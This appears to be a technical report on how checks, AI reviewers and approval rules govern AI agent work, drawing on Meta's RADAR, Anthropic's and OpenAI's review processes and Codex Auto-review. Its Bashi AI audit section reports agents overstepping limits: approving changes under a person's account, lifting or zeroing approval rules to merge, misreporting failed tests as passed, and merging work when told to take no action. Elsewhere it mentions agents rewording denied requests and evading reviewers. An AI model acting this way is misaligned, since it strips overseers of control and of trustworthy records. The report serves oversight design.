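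Running every available check prevented all wrong releases and produced the most correct results, but had the highest running cost. The risk-guided rule also prevented all wrong releases and used 31% fewer checks, but it produced 12 fewer correct results. Over the 60 cases, it saved 331 units in running costs and lost 360 units from the missing results. Full checking therefore finished 29 units ahead, which is practically a tie. If each check had cost twice as much and the rules had made the same choices, the risk-guided rule would have finished about 190 units ahead.

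Acharya and colleagues conclude that their sample also can't show whether the risk estimates place checks better than chance would. Random checking released three wrong outputs out of 111, compared with none out of 106 for the risk-guided rule. If the two methods were equally good and the errors were independent, all three would still come from random checking about 13% of the time.

Information about earlier steps made a large difference on the genetics workflow but none on the epidemic workflow, where the risk rule released 49 right results with or without it. On the genetics workflow, the rule without this information released only two right results out of 60 and withheld every output from the clean and harmless cases. Acharya and colleagues suspect that this simpler rule abstained because some steps had no optional check available and its risk estimate stayed above the cut-off.

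The harness retracted some right results because a late warning applied to a whole step rather than only to the faulty version of its output. If the workflow had already replaced that version, the harness also retracted the right results built on the replacement. The rule that ran every check lost seven right results this way, and the risk-guided rule lost six.

Because the rules shared the same cases, limits and checks, the experiment can show what each part of the harness contributed in these two workflows. It can't show how often wrong results would escape in practice, because the researchers designed the checks, planted faults that affected 55 of the 120 outputs, and made sure every fault had an approved remedy. They also added the full-checking and random-checking rules after seeing the main results.

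Even with no wrong releases among 106, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence if the releases were independent. The outputs came in pairs from only 16 groups of related cases, so the uncertainty is greater.

### Why the language models made no difference

In another part of the experiment, language models worked inside the harness as a proposer, which chose a correction from a fixed menu, and a reviewer, which had to approve each release. Acharya and colleagues tried three open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters. With two of them, the harness released exactly what it had released without a model. Two commercial models added later, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, also made no difference. The third open model, Gemma 3, reduced the number of correct results under the risk-guided rule from 100 to 84.

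The three open models approved all 846 candidates they reviewed, including 132 wrong ones. The harness called the reviewer only when no check had failed and no problem was open, and its instructions were to approve in exactly that situation. This design left the reviewer almost nothing to do, so the result doesn't show that AI review is useless.

Under the earlier instructions used in the pilot, the reviewer answered "uncertain" whenever the optional checks hadn't run, which blocked every release under the fixed rules. The researchers then told it that a missing optional check wasn't a reason to object. But the main results show that running those checks would have prevented the wrong releases, so the reviewer's doubt had some basis. The proposer couldn't act on such a doubt because its menu had no option to add a check.

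The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a stronger model that can inspect the data freely and reject what it finds. It does show that a model's approval adds no protection to a release process if the model can only agree.

### Where to put expensive checks

In Acharya and colleagues' experiment, a check cost about 2 units and a full run of the workflow about 10. Checks that call a language model can be far more expensive than the step they check. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured several kinds, including self-critique, debate between models and an AI judge. A single verifier on a single output increased the time taken by up to 28.9 times and the cost by up to 53.2 times. When checks cost this much, the owner of a long workflow has to choose which steps to check.

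Sherlock makes that choice by damaging steps deliberately and measuring the effect:

1. Run the workflow normally and record how accurate the final answer is.
2. Damage one step by changing its instructions, removing information from earlier steps or replacing its output with a faulty one. Choose among these in proportion to how often each kind of failure occurs in real systems.
3. Rerun everything after that step and measure how much worse the final answer is.
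4. Repeat with other faults. The average loss is the step's vulnerability.

Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 recorded runs, the last step was the most vulnerable, because no later step could correct its mistakes. The first step was the second most vulnerable, since a misread request affects everything that follows. Among the middle steps, those that combined more inputs were more vulnerable. Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. A small trained model picks the type of check for each step, weighing the expected gain in accuracy against the cost.

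Sherlock improved accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checking. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of a method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error. The agents used a small model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A stronger model would make fewer and different mistakes, so an owner should repeat the damage test instead of copying the order.

Which step to check first also depends on how many outputs a workflow has. Ro and colleagues found that a step's vulnerability hardly depended on how many steps it fed, but they measured damage to a single final answer. Suppose a shared source is wrong in 5% of runs, each branch adds its own error in 5%, and a check catches 80% of the errors that reach it. Over 100 runs, checking the end of one branch catches about eight wrong outputs. Checking the source prevents eight wrong outputs with two branches, 12 with three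 and 20 with five. It also catches the error before any branch does work based on it.

Other studies support checking before the end. In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) examined agents for customer service, data analysis and document processing, and found that earlier errors caused 63% of the step failures. A judge that saw only the final output flagged 41% of the failing steps, compared with 89% for a judge that examined every step and knew how the steps depended on each other. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted wrong numbers in a chain of report-writing agents. With no check, 60.7% of the wrong numbers survived. A check only at the end reduced this to 58.4%, and the same check after every handover reduced it to 16.2%.

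The end check in that experiment could detect an error but not correct it. It would still be useful in a release decision, because the owner could withhold the report. Checking every handover lowered average quality ratings from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. In about a third of the cases where the handover check caught an error, it removed the wrong number but the next agent failed to insert the right one, leaving a gap.

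For a long chain of similar steps, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for how often to check. The agent checks its work every *k* steps and, if it finds an error, goes back to the last point that passed. With *n* steps in total, an error rate of *ε* per step and a check that costs as much as *c* steps, the expected cost is

(*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *c*) × (1 − *ε*)<sup>−*k*</sup>.

The formula assumes that the check never misses an error. The table shows its results for 60 steps with a 2% error rate and a check that takes as much work as five steps.

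| Steps between checks | Expected cost, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 367 |
| 5 | 133 |
| 12 | 108 |
| 30 | 128 |
| 60 (only at the end) | 218 |

Checking every step uses most of the budget, and checking only at the end means redoing all 60 steps after any error. If the error rate rises to 10%, the best interval between checks falls from about 12 steps to five. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) uses a similar calculation for checks done by a person. It works backwards from the last step and includes the time the person takes to find and correct the mistake.

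Steps in a coding task are less uniform, so choosing the right steps to check can matter more than the interval between checks. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to spot doubtful actions by a coding agent. The agent generates and compares alternatives only when the small model flags an action. This happened on 3.43% of steps and raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 75.47% to 77.20%, at 1.09 times the cost, not counting the small model. Comparing alternatives at every step, with the agent's own model as judge, cost 3.35 times as much and solved 75.27%. The gain from selective checking is small relative to the variation between runs, but the results don't justify the cost of checking every step.

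### Running ahead of a check

Sherlock also reduces waiting by letting later steps start while a check is still running. If the check confirms the output, Sherlock keeps the later work. If the check changes the output, Sherlock discards the work that depended on it and reruns those steps from the corrected version. For example, if the check leaves the output unchanged 80% of the time and the early steps take 10 units of work, an average of 2 units is wasted.

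On the three benchmarks, running ahead cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49%. The unchecked result arrived 51% to 63% faster, but an owner who releases it at that point skips the check.

Sherlock keeps the later work if a correction barely changes the meaning, which it estimates by comparing the wording. This comparison worked reasonably well for ordinary text and tool use, but it was no better than chance for code and mathematics, as one changed character can make a program wrong. Sherlock therefore always rolls back when a check revises code or mathematics.

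Rolling back works only for steps that haven't affected anything outside the workflow. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) allows a step to run before a check has finished if the step has no outside effects (for example, it only reads data), if repeating it simply overwrites the earlier result, or if the system can hold back its effect until the check passes, for example by keeping an email as a draft. An agent can therefore prepare a payment while a check on the invoice is still running, but it must not send the payment until the check has passed.

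## Who approves: people, AI reviewers and automatic rules

Before an agent's work takes effect, a person, an AI reviewer or an automatic rule has to approve it. In software, this usually happens on a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can examine before it joins the shared code. The approver used to be one of the author's colleagues. By late 2026, several large companies let software approve some changes on its own, and opinions differ on which changes still need a person's approval.

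The main reason is the volume of code to review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that developers at Meta submitted 51% more changes per month than a year earlier, and that the changes people landed were about twice as long. Together, these figures suggest roughly three times as much code to review per developer. Over the same period, the share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell.

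### Meta's automatic route for low-risk changes

Meta's system, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), puts each change through a series of checks:

1. It identifies who or what wrote the change and whether that source may use the automatic route.
2. Fixed rules exclude some kinds of code. Open-source code, code that requires additional reviews and code that falls under US financial reporting law always go to a person.
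3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live service. RADAR compares this risk score with a threshold.
4. An AI reviewer reads the change. It looks for safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and for warning signs, such as a likely bug or a security flaw. It accepts the change only if every edit is of a safe kind and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
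5. If the remaining automated checks pass, RADAR lands the change. Changes from automated sources wait for a set time first, during which a person can still reject them.

If a change fails any of these checks, it goes to a human reviewer. The conditions depend on the source:

| Source of the change | Risk score needed | Does an AI review each change? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script that makes the same kind of edit everywhere | None | No | Meta has approved the script itself |
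| Script that uses an AI model | Safest 20% of changes | Yes | Meta has reviewed the script's settings |
| AI agent following a "runbook", a prepared prompt for one type of job | Safest 20%, or 50% for runbooks with a strong record | Yes | A clean record over 60 days and a daily limit |
| Person | Safest 5% | Yes | Suitable role and a team on call for problems |

These are typical thresholds, and each organisation within Meta can set its own. One organisation in effect skips the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

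A runbook has a clean record if it has had no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. RADAR also rejects any runbook with "test" in its name, because Meta doesn't want agents changing its tests without human oversight. An agent that could edit the tests could weaken the checks on its other work.

Changes that people write have two levels of approval. At the first, the author can land the change immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

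RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720. Compared with other changes, RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate, and engineers reverted them a third as often. Specialists examined the incidents, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", presumably meaning that a person wouldn't have caught them either.

RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. A change in that group would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one of the other 90%, even if all of them were reviewed the same way. Selection could therefore explain a large part of the gap. To measure the effect of removing the human reviewer, Meta would have to send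 a random sample of eligible changes to people and compare the results.

Meta also calculates the rates per change reviewed rather than per change landed. This can make the rates look lower, because a change that never landed can't cause an incident or be reverted. Counting only landed changes would raise the rates by at most 61%. The incident rate would still be about a thirtieth of the rate for other changes, but the revert rate could be more than half the rate for other changes.

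Meta relaxed the risk-score threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.3%, and Meta saw no sign that safety had got worse, though it ran no statistical test. Median review time was 35% lower for RADAR-reviewed changes than for human-reviewed ones. The paper reports a cut of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible. It may mean that changes with human review took several times as long.

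In its playbook for AI coding, PyTorch (2026), an open-source machine-learning project, announced plans for its own version of RADAR. Only maintainers who can already approve changes to the affected files will be able to use automatic approval, so an outside contributor's change will still need a maintainer's approval even if it looks safe. The project says it intends to speed up changes that are already easy to review without lowering its standard for accepting code.

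### Risk rules at other companies

Vercel, the web-hosting company, merges 58% of the pull requests in its largest code repository without human review. A language model rates the risk of each pull request. It has to quote lines from the change, then explain its reasoning, before giving a rating, so that the rating depends on the code rather than the pull request's title. It rated 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of security changes as high risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes.

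Vercel prefers unnecessary reviews to missed risks, since they take only a reviewer's time. But the model rates a change as low risk if it finds no evidence of danger. This works for a change of colour, but it is less safe when the danger lies in code outside the change. A serious false pass is most likely among the 7% of data changes and 8% of security changes that the model didn't rate as high risk, so those are the ones to examine by hand.

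Engineers can also game a risk rule. The retailer Zalando approves 33% of its pull requests automatically, using a model whose rules came from the company's past incidents. According to VirtusLab's *Policy-based auto-approval*, engineers got around the system by splitting their pull requests into smaller ones. A rule that rates each piece separately may underestimate the risk, because changes that look harmless individually can be dangerous together. One remedy would be to rate all of an engineer's recent changes to the same part of the code together.

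Ona, which sells software agents, already had an agent commenting on every pull request, and engineers accepted 88% of its comments. Stark describes how Ona spent two weeks identifying the pull requests where the human reviewer had added nothing except approval. These were small, passed their tests and didn't touch sensitive areas or infrastructure. Ona based its policy for low-risk changes on this pattern. The policy doesn't let engineers classify their own work as low risk.

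The 88% figure is weak support for letting the agent approve changes. It measures how often the agent's objections are correct, but the safety of its approvals depends on how often it fails to flag a real fault. The two-week comparison is more relevant, but it can't reveal faults that the agent and the human reviewer both missed.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI review AI-written code

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes how the team checks a change:

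1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent then reviews the change without the first agent's working history.
2. Once there is a pull request, automated tests run on it, and any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review looks for security flaws. Open findings from either review block the merge.
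4. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
5. The tests run again on the latest version of the code. Anthropic's own staff use the change before it gradually reaches other users.

The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, so for many changes no second person has to look at the code.

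From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The lower share is good evidence that the process didn't break down as volume grew. But reverts don't include faults that nobody noticed or that engineers fixed with another change, and the improvement may have come partly from better code rather than better review.

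The process has also gone wrong. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, according to paddo's *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026).

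A limit like this saves computing time and prevents some false passes, because an author who keeps resubmitting until the reviewer has no objections gives that reviewer repeated chances to approve flawed work.

Anthropic recommends a stricter arrangement in its customer guidance on using AI in review. It advises that the AI's findings should neither approve nor block a change, and that a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, should still have to approve it.

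Anthropic's newest product, Claude Ship, leaves more of that choice to the customer. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched it in late November as a set of agents that work on pull requests. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) lists three of these agents. Code Review, which looks for bugs, is generally available, while Claude Approvals and PR Steward, which follows up on an open pull request, are in beta. The team uses its repository settings and an optional policy file to decide what may merge.

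A developer can also try the process alone with the command "/ship". Claude then opens a pull request, reviews it and fixes the problems it considers valid. It deals with failed checks, conflicts with other people's changes and reviewers' comments for up to seven days. The command doesn't commit pending changes to the files that set its own rules, so a developer has to commit those separately. This is useful because an agent shouldn't be able to loosen the policy that decides whether its work can merge.

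OpenAI also has an AI model review every internal pull request, both to find bugs and as a safety measure, reasoning that nobody can assume a system that writes code is trustworthy or correct. It found that the reviewer caught more real faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code.

### Should a person approve every change?

Some of the strongest support for human approval comes from audit and security rules. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) cites a draft of SLSA, a software security framework, that requires two trusted people to agree to each change to protected code. Anthropic also advises customers to keep requiring a person's approval. A named person has then accepted the change and can explain that decision if something goes wrong.

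Review also spreads knowledge. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that having to read other people's code and ask them questions kept a team's understanding of its software consistent. Ronacher accepts that much of the delay review caused was waste and doesn't argue that a person must approve everything. A low revert rate doesn't show that a team has kept this shared understanding, because the team may release few faulty changes and still lose track of how its system works.

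Meta and Vercel argue that people should review only risky changes, because human attention is scarce and reviewing a colour change leaves less of it for a change to the payment system. Meta's low incident rate is the best evidence for this view. Even allowing for selection, it shows that a company can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents, so human review of them would catch little.

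Others would replace most reading with better tests and quick recovery. Willison writes that reading every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change". Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends end-to-end tests, which run the whole program as a user would; property tests, which check that a general rule holds for many inputs; and differential tests, which compare the results of two versions. According to Manji, Martin Monperrus goes further and argues that inspection by agents will replace human code review. The Claude Code team's falling revert share is the best evidence for this approach, though the team still requires human approval for its riskiest changes.

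Tests rarely catch faults that nobody thought to test for, and rollback does little about faults that nobody notices after release. The argument for human approval is therefore strongest where a fault would be both serious and hard to see.

The disagreement is partly about what a human approver would have caught, which none of these figures measures because each compares different groups of changes or different months. The figures support dropping human approval for narrow classes of change with a good record, but not for new or sensitive code.

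### What a human approval is worth under load

A human reviewer works as a second check. In the earlier example, a second check that passed half of the remaining wrong candidates raised the share of right ones from 87.7% to 93.1%. A hurried reviewer who approves 90% of the wrong ones would raise it only to 88.3%, but the record of the approval would look the same as a more careful reviewer's.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. The share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. This increase doesn't show how many serious faults people had been missing, since some of the pull requests without comments may have had nothing wrong with them.

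Even experts with enough time can find reviewing difficult. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher describes hiring very experienced engineers to judge whether the AI reviewer's comments were correct. The engineers found this hard because the code wasn't theirs and they weren't responsible for maintaining it. Familiarity with the code doesn't fully solve the problem, since the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had already merged.

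Manji, the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds software for credit analysis, surveyed the company's two other engineers about how they review code. One reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line", while agents run the tests and draft the review. This engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides whether to approve. Re-approving a change after an update that left the code the same took almost no effort.

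Both engineers said that review mattered when they compared a change with something outside it. One found a test that had passed in the automated checks but failed three times out of five on the engineer's own computer. The other mentioned trying boundary values, the extreme inputs where programs often fail. Review added little when they only read the code or confirmed what the automated checks had already shown. Two people are a small sample, and Manji is their manager, but their answers agree with the earlier finding that checking new evidence adds more than repeating an old check.

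Teams can use human reviewers' time better by asking for this kind of evidence. A team could ask a reviewer to run one test on real data or answer a specific question about the design, rather than to approve 900 changed lines. The approval record can then include what the reviewer tried and what happened.

### The Bashi AI audit

Manji's main finding is that an approval may not come from a person. Bashi AI was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data, and had to explain how every change reached its product. From 3 October 2026, a change could reach the main version of the code only if an account other than the author's approved it and the required test passed.

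In the following two weeks, 263 changes reached the main version, not counting routine updates by a bot, and every one met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that a Claude Code session had submitted through Manji's GitHub account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. In 57 of the 71 cases, there were also signs that another agent had helped to build the change, although the record showed two people.

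Manji had decided on some of those 71 changes personally and let an agent pass on the decisions, and had left others to agents with instructions to look for faults. Nobody recorded which were which, so it's no longer possible to find out. The other 192 changes had an engineer's approval, but Manji couldn't check whether agents had submitted any of those.

Manji had the analysis depend on saved logs of agent sessions as well as GitHub's records. The logs showed that, before the rule settled down in October, agents had also changed the controls:

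- On 25 September, one session applied the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and agents merged nine pull requests before restoring it.
- On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later.
- On 1 October, a merging script looked at the wrong status and recorded four changes as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.

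Written instructions were not enough to prevent such actions. In August, an agent instructed to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team later wrote down 45 corrections for its agents, but software fully enforced only three of them.

Human approvals could also fail to record what the reviewer meant. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it counted both as ordinary ones, and the changes merged without the fix. A reviewer who wants something done before the merge should request changes and approve later.

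The audit covered three people at one start-up, so it can't show how common these problems are. Manji also ran the agents, did the analysis with Claude's help and wrote the paper. But any team whose agents use its members' accounts could have the same gap in its records, and the usual check on the approval rule wouldn't detect it.

### Separate identities and independent reviewers

Manji recommends giving each agent its own account, so that the record shows which approvals came from agents. This doesn't stop agents from approving changes on GitHub, because an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. A team can require approval from a code owner and list only people as code owners. Agents can then comment on a change and even merge it, but their approval doesn't satisfy the rule. Only people should be able to change the rule.

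If an agent opens a pull request from its own account, however, the person who told it what to write doesn't count as the author and could approve it alone. GitHub closes this gap for its own coding agent by not counting that person's approval. The "/ship" command avoids the gap by opening the pull request under the developer's name, but the record then doesn't show that an agent prepared the change.

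The choice of rule matters more now that AI approvals can count. Since September 2026, GitHub's Copilot reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count toward the required number, so a team that requires "one approval" may get it from software without intending to. The Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's. Bashi AI hadn't yet adopted separate identities when Manji finished the study, so the paper's recommendations are untested there.

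Separate accounts show who acted, but two agents with different accounts can still make the same mistakes. In the Claude Code team's process, Claude writes most of the code, looks for the bugs and votes on the findings. The blogger paddo argues, with some evidence from personal logs, that a different company's model should also take part. In 51 cases, a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them it found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One of these bugs could make the program count a refund twice.

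These numbers are rough because one large pull request produced 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The comparison also lacked a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Separately, though, one Claude model failed the same two tests on a change in all four runs, while a Google model passed them every time, as would be expected if runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

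About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, so somebody has to check them before anyone acts on them. A person who checks only what an agent reports can remove false alarms, but will probably miss the faults that the agent missed. To catch those, the reviewer needs to try something that the agent didn't.

### Approving single actions

Agents also need approval for individual actions, such as running a command or sending data to a website, while they work. The approver has seconds rather than hours to decide, and requests can arrive every few minutes.

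Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands without asking. It used to need the user's approval for anything else. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that frequent requests led some people to switch off the restrictions and others to approve commands they didn't fully understand. A sizable minority responded by allowing every command that began with the word "python", which permits almost anything.

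In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides on these requests based on what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. The working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat a refusal as an obstacle, so OpenAI gave the decision to an agent with no other job.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and Auto-review examined the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. Codex continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people had three requests to answer instead of 720.

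OpenAI measured how many dangerous actions the reviewer stops mainly with invented cases, because really dangerous requests are rare in its own work:

| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as weakening security or doing something irreversible | 90.3% |
| Actions from instructions planted by an attacker: running the attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
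| The planted-instruction test with deletion and tampering included | 90.2% |
| Runs from a hard monitoring benchmark, where denying any action counts | 96.1% |

OpenAI says that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases in the third test because they weren't serious enough to deny.

These figures give a rough idea of how often an approved action is dangerous. Suppose all seven denials in the sample were correct and the reviewer catches 90.3% of dangerous requests in real use, as it did in the first test. The sample would then have contained about 7.75 dangerous requests, and the reviewer would have missed 0.75 of them, or about one in every 950 actions it approved. The rate would be lower if some denials were mistaken, but higher if real dangers are harder to recognise than the invented ones.

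A rate of one in 950 is acceptable for downloading a public file, but it is slightly above the 0.1% cut-off estimated earlier for the command that deleted Grigorev's database. An owner could therefore let the AI reviewer decide on most requests and require a person's approval only for a short list of irreversible commands. The person would also have time to read the requests, since there would be three instead of 720.

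An agent can respond to a denial by trying something else, so the risks of repeated attempts apply here too. Auto-review gives a reason for each denial, and in more than half of cases Codex then finds an acceptable alternative. The system stops the run after repeated denials to prevent Codex from rewording a request until it is approved.

Trębacz and colleagues don't present Auto-review as a guarantee. Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and it doesn't monitor what happens inside the sandbox. An agent that hides its purpose could also make a harmful request look harmless.

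For payments, an owner can limit the harm without relying on the reviewer's judgment. Under an open AP2 mandate, described earlier, the user approves a budget in advance. With a $200 limit, a wrong purchase that everyone misses can cost at most $200, and a person needs to approve only purchases above the limit. The limit has to apply to the total as well as to each purchase, or an agent could split one large payment into several small ones, as Zalando's engineers split their pull requests.

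## Testing a release rule before and after it goes live

Most release rules depend on measured error rates, so the owner has to test each rule on tasks that weren't used to build it, and keep measuring the error rate after launch. A spending limit, by contrast, holds even if nobody knows how often the agent is wrong.

### Three sets of past tasks

The owner divides past tasks into three sets and uses them in order:

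1. Build the rule on the first set, for example by collecting a pool of past failures or fitting a risk model.
2. Choose the settings on the second set, such as the cut-off and the limit on attempts.
3. Fix every setting, run the rule on the third set and report the result, whatever it is.

Cho and Sun took their pool of failures from one set, chose how strict to make the release rule on another, and reported results on 178 final tasks.

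Without the third set, a setting that did well by luck can be mistaken for a good one. Suppose ten settings each have a true failure rate of 5%, and each releases 60 candidates. Each setting has a 4.6% chance of showing no failures. If their results were independent, there would be a 38% chance that at least one showed no failures.

Related tasks belong in the same set, because otherwise the final test will contain near-copies of tasks the owner has already used for tuning. Acharya and colleagues made 240 test cases, several from each query or combination of epidemic parameters, and kept all the cases from one source in the same set. A software team could keep all the tasks from one project together. It could instead build the rule on older tasks and test it on newer ones, which is closer to how the team will use the rule.

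An oracle then labels the candidates, and neither the agent nor the rule may access it. Acharya and colleagues stored the expected answers separately and matched them to the records only after each run finished. Automated tests confirmed that the running system never loaded the oracle and that decisions stayed the same when the test cases were renamed. A coding agent may go looking for hidden tests, so it needs a stronger barrier, such as keeping them on a machine it can't reach.

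If the budget allows, each test run should continue to the last permitted attempt, and the oracle should label every candidate, including those the rule would withhold. Cho and Sun did this, so they could compare rules on the same saved runs with almost no extra work. Reusing runs is valid only if the rule only decides when to stop. If it also sends feedback to the agent, a different rule would have led to different candidates, so the owner has to run the agent again.

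### Results and baselines

The test report should give five results for every rule, with the counts behind each percentage:

- false releases, with those on infeasible tasks listed separately
- coverage
- failure rate among releases
- delay, including time spent on tasks that ended in abstention
- cost of computing, checking and reviewers' time

The counts matter because a failure rate of 0% could mean 0 failures in 114 releases or 0 in 2. Averages also depend on which tasks they include. At α = 0.10, Cho and Sun's rule took an average of 6.3 turns when it released something on a feasible task, but 7.6 turns per task over the whole test, because every abstention used all ten turns. Acharya and colleagues divided by the same 120 requested outputs for every rule, so that a rule couldn't improve its score by failing to produce a candidate.

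The report should also list what each wrong release would have damaged. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so two rules that each allow three wrong releases may differ greatly in how much harm they would cause.

Comparing the rule with simple baselines shows whether it is worth having. One baseline is to release the first candidate on every task. On Cho and Sun's 178 tasks, this would have produced 126 right results and 52 wrong ones. With the earlier penalties of 180 units for a wrong release and 30 for an abstention, the total penalty would have been 9,360 units. Another baseline is to release nothing, which would have incurred 5,340 units. A rule with a higher total than that is worse than not using the agent at all. The evidence rule at α = 0.10 incurred 1,920 units. None of these totals includes computing.

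A baseline that releases every output has to be measured on its own complete runs. Acharya and colleagues tried to reconstruct one from runs that had stopped at the first failed check. In those runs, 67 of the 120 outputs were never produced, so the share of wrong outputs could have been anywhere from 4% to 60%.

The remaining baseline is random checking, which uses the same budget to check randomly chosen candidates. If it does as well as the rule, the rule's way of choosing what to check adds nothing. In the experiment with planted faults, the difference between random and risk-guided checking was too small to be conclusive. The two methods made nearly the same number of checks (251 and 248), but random checking cost about 11% more per case, so at equal cost it would have made slightly fewer checks.

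### What a small test can prove

If a rule makes a false release on a share *r* of infeasible tasks, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For Cho and Sun's 30 infeasible tasks, *r* is 9.5%, so their result of no false releases at α = 0.10 only just supports the 10% limit and can't support a limit of 5% or 1%. None of the 114 releases at that setting were wrong, which is compatible with a failure rate among releases of up to 2.6%.

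The table shows how many independent cases a test needs, depending on how many failures turn up.

| To show that the rate is below | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The owner has to choose the sample size in advance, because adding tasks until the results look good amounts to taking the test repeatedly.

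Infeasible tasks may also be hard to find. If they make up 30 in every 178, as in Cho and Sun's experiment, an owner needs about 1,770 tasks to find 299 of them.

The number of tasks is a better measure of sample size than the number of attempts, because attempts at one task share the same wording, tests and gaps in the model's knowledge. Ten attempts at each of thirty infeasible tasks give 300 attempts, but they are weaker evidence of a rate below 1% than 300 separate tasks would be. On the pattern-matching problem, all ten programs were wrong and all ten scored 29 out of 30, so the last nine added almost no information.

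Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of observations in each group and *ρ* measures how alike observations in the same group are, from 0 to 1. With ten attempts per task and *ρ* at 0.5, 300 attempts count as about 55 independent ones. If all attempts at the same task give identical results, they count as 30. Since *ρ* is usually unknown, the safe choice is to count tasks, or groups of related tasks.

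*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency by running each task several times, calculating (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup> from the task's success rate *p*, and averaging the result over all tasks. An agent that solves the same 80% of tasks on every run and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36. Both solve 80% of tasks on average, but another attempt can help only the second agent. An owner can apply the same formula to the rule's decisions to see how often the same task leads to a release on one run and an abstention on the next.

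### When the oracle is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems and solutions, and the grading compared final numerical answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several problems wrong. The researchers then consulted the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions to those problems. The model's answer matched the corrected solution each time, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

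If three of those errors had stayed in the answer key, the measured failure rate would have been 8% instead of 2%. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and they accepted the different choices the agents had made. Such problems need a different fix from wrong solutions, because they have no single correct answer until someone specifies the missing conventions.

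Oracle errors matter more as agents improve. Suppose 10 of 1,000 released candidates are wrong. The oracle fails nine of them, but it also fails 2% of the 990 correct ones, or about 20. The measured failure rate is then 2.9%, when the true rate is 1%, and about two thirds of the measured failures are correct candidates.

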